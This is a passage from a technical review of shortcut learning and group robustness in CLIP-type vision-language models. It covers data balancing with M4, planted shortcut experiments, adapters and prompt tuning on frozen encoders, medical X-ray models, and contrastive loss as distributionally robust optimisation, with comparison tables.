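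The spurious-aware method did worse in the RaVL experiments, where its worst-group accuracy was 33.6%, lower than that of upsampled fine-tuning. In those experiments it had to use inferred groups, and it could not use its text losses because the text encoder was frozen.

### Other approaches in 2025 and 2026

More recent work on shortcuts in image-text models has explored remedies that need no group labels. Kim and colleagues found that contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP less accurate on both minority groups of Waterbirds, a dataset it had not trained on. Their method, StarFT, uses a language model to list likely distractions, such as "in the mountains" or "on the beach", and adds them to the captions. It then penalises the model if its response to these altered captions drifts from that of the original CLIP. They report that StarFT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by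 14.3% and average accuracy by 3.0%.

Other methods train only a small module on CLIP's embeddings, as in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), or balance the data before contrastive pretraining. *MicroCLIP* (2026) balances a set of microscope images by discarding some examples of common cell types and structures.

Adding a group-based term to the CLIP loss does not always help. FairCLIP, a method from 2024, penalises differences between demographic groups in how similar images are to their own captions. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, repeated its experiments on eye scans with clinical notes and added a dataset of faces. The penalty made the groups' similarity scores more alike but improved neither fairness nor accuracy. The original code also selected models on the test set, and its similarity scores depended more on the other pairs in the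 batch than they would under the published formula.

The penalty can be zero even when the classifier fails on an entire group. Suppose scans from two groups of patients all have a similarity of 0.30 to the correct diagnosis. If the similarity to the wrong diagnosis is 0.20 in one group and 0.32 in the other, the model is right about every patient in the first group and wrong about every patient in the second. The penalty would still be zero because it compares only the similarities to the correct text. The classification loss in VL-GDRO compares both texts, so it would be higher for the second group.

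## Data balancing in contrastive pretraining and reweighting of pretrained models

CLIP learns associations from hundreds of millions of captioned images before anyone fine-tunes it. Researchers can try to balance the images before pretraining, or leave the pretrained encoders unchanged and balance the training of a small module on top of them.

### How M4 balances image-text data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested data balancing in contrastive pretraining. They trained more than 150 models, showing each CLIP model one billion image-text pairs from WebLI, a collection of web images. They wanted to remove both representation bias, which concerns how often a group appears (for example, when 80% of the people pictured are men), and association bias, which concerns what a group appears with (for example, when nurses are mostly women).

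Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching (M4), gives every image-text pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the pair has attribute $k$, such as a person perceived as a man, and 0 otherwise. Let $\pi_k$ be the desired share of that attribute, and let $y_r$ be 1 if the pair involves occupation $r$. M4 looks for weights such that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\big|\le\epsilon_R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\big|\le\epsilon_D$$

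for every attribute and occupation, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition sets how common each attribute is overall, and the second makes it equally common within each occupation. M4 keeps the weights as even as it can and treats violations as penalties, so it still returns an answer when no weights meet all the conditions.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the weights as probabilities of keeping a pair, rather than multiplying the losses by them, because earlier studies had found that subsampling worked better. The conditions allowed them to keep 90% of the data.

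M4 differs from upsampling groups defined by label and attribute. Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of people, 50 of them nurses, and the target is an equal number of men and women. The table shows the most photographs M4 could keep with zero tolerance.

| Group | Photographs | Kept by M4 | Share after M4 | Share of draws with group upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male nurses | 10 | 10 | 1.4% | 25% |
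| Female nurses | 40 | 10 | 1.4% | 25% |
| Other men | 590 | 360 | 48.6% | 25% |
| Other women | 360 | 360 | 48.6% | 25% |

Group upsampling and M4 both remove the association between gender and nursing. Group upsampling also makes nurses half of the examples drawn, whereas M4 leaves them rare. M4 also works better with many overlapping attributes. Two attributes and ten occupations could form up to 4,096 groups, but M4 has to meet only 22 conditions. However, M4 balances only pairs of properties, so an association among three, such as gender, occupation and setting, can survive.

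The theory that weights lose their effect once a model fits its training data is less of a worry here. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a model does not fit its training data when it sees billions of examples only a few times.

### Which biases fell

To measure representation bias, the researchers showed each model 8,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the probabilities it gave to "man" and "woman". A model with no evidence of gender should favour neither. Balancing the data reduced the bias, while training on a larger amount of unbalanced data did not. The data in the last 10% of training largely determined the result, so brief fine-tuning on balanced data effectively reduced the bias.

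Association bias was harder to remove. It changed gradually with the amount of training on balanced data, whether the balanced data came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing the data from the start.

They also tried removing correlations between gender and proxies for occupations, such as computers and briefcases. A model might otherwise link pilots to men because cockpits resemble machines, which appear with men elsewhere in the data. Compared with balancing without proxies, including them reduced representation bias but worsened association bias, probably because M4 could not meet all the conditions at once. None of this balancing significantly changed how well the models could recognise a person's perceived gender.

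Balancing the data improved image classification on average but made image-text retrieval worse. The researchers traced both effects to the removal of pictures of people. ImageNet contains few such pictures, while more than 40% of the images in COCO, a standard retrieval benchmark, show people.

The decline in retrieval performance disappeared in a second experiment, which used SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that scores each image-text pair separately, and a filter that discarded poorly matched pairs. Each model trained on ten billion examples, and the balanced version included the proxies. To measure association bias, the researchers gave the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which showed, for example, a nurse. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, on three sets of pictures, followed by three measures of quality in percent.

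| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Gender gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right image in the top five | 73.4 | 73.7 |

Much of the bias remained after balancing. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time for the worst occupation, and it still did so about 65% of the time after balancing. The gains in quality are small and reported without error margins, so it is safer to conclude only that balancing did no visible harm. Because the loss, the filter and the length of training changed together, the experiment cannot show which of them removed the drop in retrieval performance.

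These measures also differ from worst-group accuracy. They show whether a model favours one gender when it should not, but a model could become more neutral and still recognise male nurses poorly.

### A shortcut that balancing cannot remove

M4 works because the data contain some exceptions to the shortcut, such as male nurses. In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a shortcut that had no exceptions. They gave each image its own number, overlaid the digits on the picture and added the same digits to its captions. One caption became "A player up to bat in a baseball game 1 0 1 9 9 ...". A model could then match images to captions by reading only the numbers.

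They fine-tuned CLIP and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch, on two collections with five captions per image. With numbers in the test data, both models matched images and captions perfectly. For test data without numbers, the table gives the percentage of images for which the model ranked a correct caption first, including results for two possible remedies.

| Model and data | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers, plus LTD | With numbers, plus IFM |
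|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9 | 57.2 | 64.0 | 73.8 |
| CLIP, COCO | 63.8 | 13.6 | 18.9 | 23.4 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6 | 0.1 | 24.7 | 0.0 |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |

VSE++ had learned only the numbers. CLIP had lost some of what it had learned earlier, and its overall retrieval score fell below that of CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIP did as well as usual when the digits appeared only in the images or only in the captions, so the digits were not simply obscuring the pictures.

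Latent target decoding (LTD) makes the caption's embedding retain enough information to reconstruct a separate language model's encoding of the caption. Implicit feature modification (IFM) alters the similarity scores during training to make the features the model currently relies on less useful. LTD helped both models and IFM helped only CLIP, but neither method restored normal performance.

Bleeker and colleagues did not test balancing, but it would fail as it does on a dataset with no minority examples, because matching by number works for every training pair. Upsampling an image would also copy its number.

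Someone would have to create the exceptions, for instance by erasing some numbers or giving the same number to unrelated images. Another experiment supports this: when the researchers drew numbers from a small range, several pairs in a batch shared a number, so the models had to use the content to tell those pairs apart, and they lost less accuracy. The planted numbers are artificial, but a marker on an X-ray can act as the same kind of shortcut, as in Gao and colleagues' analysis.

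### Small modules on frozen encoders

If both of CLIP's encoders stay fixed, a researcher can compute each image's embedding once and train only a small module. This module may be a linear classifier or an adapter, a small network that transforms the embedding before zero-shot classification. In prompt tuning, trainable vectors replace the words "a photo of a" in front of the class name.

Ordinary training of a linear classifier or adapter on a pretrained model can make a shortcut worse. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) started from a CLIP-RN50 model whose zero-shot accuracy on the worst group of CelebA was 74.0%. A linear classifier trained with ERM lowered this to 11.9% and an adapter to 36.1%, although both raised average accuracy from 81.9% to more than 94%. But on Living-17, a set of animal photographs with balanced training groups,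 both greatly improved worst-group accuracy.

Their remedy, the contrastive adapter, infers the groups from CLIP's errors. For each class, it pulls the embeddings of images that zero-shot CLIP got wrong towards those it got right, and pushes them away from similar images of other classes. It also upsamples the misclassified images until they are as common as the correctly classified ones. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method, contrastive feature recalibration (CFR). CFR first trains CLIP's projection layer with ERM, then moves the embeddings of images that the trained model misclassifies towards the centre of their class.

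*Project-Probe-Aggregate* infers the groups by deliberately training a bad classifier:

1. Remove from each image embedding the directions that correspond to the class names. A classifier trained on the rest has to rely more on features such as the background.
2. Split each class into the images this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, and treat the two parts as groups.
3. Train a second linear classifier to predict the group, with a correction for group size.
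4. Add up the weights of the groups in each class to obtain a classifier for the original task.

If $h_g$ is the classifier's score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is that group's share of the training data, the loss in the third step is essentially

$$-\log\frac{e^{h_g+\log\beta_g}}{\sum_{g'}e^{h_{g'}+\log\beta_{g'}}}.$$

During training, the term $\log\beta_g$ favours common groups, so the scores do not need to. The final classifier uses only the scores, which removes the advantage for common groups. The published version multiplies $\log\beta_g$ by a tuned constant close to 1.

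The method only approximates the rule that minimises the average error over groups, although it is claimed to minimise that error. The best rule divides each group's probability by the group's share of the data and adds the results within each class, whereas the method adds their logarithms. If the corrected probabilities are 0.50 and 0.01 for the two groups of one class, and 0.30 and 0.19 for those of the other, the best rule picks the first class and the method picks the second. The method may still be accurate in practice.

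On Waterbirds, the inferred minority groups contained 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Contrastive adapters' use of zero-shot errors found only 26.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations*, ask CLIP directly whether each bird is in a forest or on water. This gives more accurate groups than clustering or ERM errors, but someone must name the shortcut first. They then weight each example in group $g$ in proportion to

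$$\frac{1}{n_g}\exp\big[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\big],$$

where $\bar p_g$ is the average probability the model gives to the right label in that group. At $\eta=0$ this is ordinary upweighting by group size. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to groups the model finds hard, as group DRO does. A further step gives every class the same total weight.

*Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Wilson and Lei, 2024) uses true group labels instead. At each step, its algorithm looks for a change to the prompt that makes the group losses more equal without raising the highest one. Users can also set a target for each group's relative loss to trade worst-group accuracy against average accuracy.

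### How the methods compare

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for two CLIP models, the smaller RN50 and the larger ViT-L/14. "Inferred" means that the method inferred the training groups instead of being given them. Phan and colleagues used a version of the larger model that takes higher-resolution images, and reported CLIP results only for Waterbirds.

| Method | Training groups | Comparison from | RN50, Waterbirds | RN50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
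|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, linear classifier | None | *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | True | same | 75.1 | 84.1 | 90.8 | 88.3 |
| Balanced last-layer retraining | True | same | 73.2 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 85.6 |
| Contrastive adapter | Inferred | same | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |
| CFR | Inferred | same | 76.9 | 73.7 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | Inferred | same | 84.3 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
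| ERM, prompt | None | Jiang and colleagues | 49.1 | 32.2 | 58.4 | 23.9 |
| Group DRO, prompt | True | same | 83.7 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Debiased prompt tuning | Inferred | same | 81.2 | 90.0 | 86.5 | 88.4 |
| ERM, prompt | None | Phan and colleagues | 64.6 | – | 84.3 | – |
| Group DRO, prompt | True | same | 76.7 | – | 90.5 | – |
| Controllable prompt tuning | True | same | 79.8 | – | 91.9 | – |

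Every method that balanced the groups did much better than ERM with the same kind of module. CLIP's embeddings therefore already contained most of the information needed to recognise the birds and hair colours, as earlier experiments on last-layer retraining suggest. Zhang and Ré caution that this may not hold for images very different from those in CLIP's pretraining data.

Inferred groups often worked as well as true ones. Project-Probe-Aggregate, which infers its groups, beat group DRO on three of the four combinations of model and dataset, even though group DRO had the true group labels. This advantage cannot have come from better groups, because giving Project-Probe-Aggregate the true groups on RN50 still raised its worst-group accuracy, though only from 84.3% to 86.8% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 91.5% on CelebA. The correction for group size had a much larger effect. Without it,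 worst-group accuracy with inferred groups was 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA.

Most of the methods that inferred groups still used some group labels. Zhang and Ré tuned contrastive adapters on validation data with group labels, and Project-Probe-Aggregate selected its models by worst-group validation accuracy. Jiang and colleagues report that debiased prompt tuning needed no group labels for tuning or model selection. It came within 2.5 points of prompt-tuned group DRO in every column.

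Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Prompt-tuned group DRO with RN50 on Waterbirds scored 83.7% in one paper and 76.7% in another, a gap larger than most differences between competing methods. Papers also disagree on the baseline for zero-shot CLIP. For ViT-L/14 on CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is 27.0% in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, 62.1% in Zhang and Ré's paper, 74.0% in *SAGE*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), and 82.9% in Jiang and colleagues' paper. The wording of the prompts is a likely cause. *SAGE* tries to improve zero-shot classification by choosing, for each image, the prompts that separate the classes most clearly. A method's reported gain over zero-shot CLIP therefore depends heavily on which baseline its developers used.

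### CLIP-type models for chest X-rays

Specialised models also learn shortcuts. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models pretrained on medical images and text. One task was to recognise a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A model that relies on the drain will recognise patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need a diagnosis.

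The researchers compared performance on patients with and without drains, using a measure of precision and recall on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the patients with collapsed lungs had drains. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was close to chance on this task. The pattern is consistent with the models using drains as a shortcut, but doctors may also be more likely to insert drains when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is easier to see. Testing the models on the same X-rays with the drains digitally removed would separate the two explanations.

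Performance also varied with patients' age, and less clearly with sex or race. A small neural network could predict all three from the image embeddings, though this does not prove that the models used these attributes for diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues did not test any remedies. Upsampling or group DRO would need groups defined by both diagnosis and whether a drain is present, but the available drain annotations cover only patients with a collapsed lung. For everyone else, the researchers had to train a separate network to detect drains.

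### Robustness to negatives is not robustness to groups

Like *Model Steering*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the contrastive loss as a form of DRO over the negatives, and they prove the equivalence. Let $f(x,y)$ be the similarity of image $x$ to caption $y$, let $y^+$ be the image's own caption, and let $Q_0$ be the distribution from which training draws the negatives. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant, a standard form of the loss is equivalent to

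$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-f(x,y^+)+\max_{Q:\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|Q_0)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,f(x,y)\Big].$$

The temperature τ is related to the size δ of the set of distributions by $\tau\approx\sqrt{V/2\delta}$, where $V$ is the variance of the negatives' similarities. A lower temperature therefore means a larger set and more weight on the most similar captions. A caption with a similarity of 0.3 gets about 17 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.1 at a temperature of 0.07, but only 1.5 times at 0.5.

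Wu and colleagues argue that this makes contrastive training tolerant of false negatives. In an image-only experiment on the STL10 dataset, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9%, about as high as methods designed to handle false negatives. They also warn that the loss can put too much weight on the hardest negatives and on outliers. The loss still averages over all images, so it does not protect any named group.

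### Group DRO from the start of pretraining

These experiments did not test group DRO from the start of large-scale contrastive pretraining. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced the pretraining data with fixed sampling probabilities, and the tests of group DRO on CLIP all began with a pretrained model. Starting early might matter, because association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data.

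Such a run would need group labels for a billion or more pairs, almost certainly inferred by another model, and a group loss that does not depend on the other captions in the batch. VL-GDRO's separate classification loss avoids that dependence, but only for classes listed in advance. Group DRO can also overweight a group whose web captions are often wrong. A useful experiment would train separate models with ordinary sampling, M4 and group DRO on the same pairs and inferred groups, then compare their zero-shot accuracy on each group.
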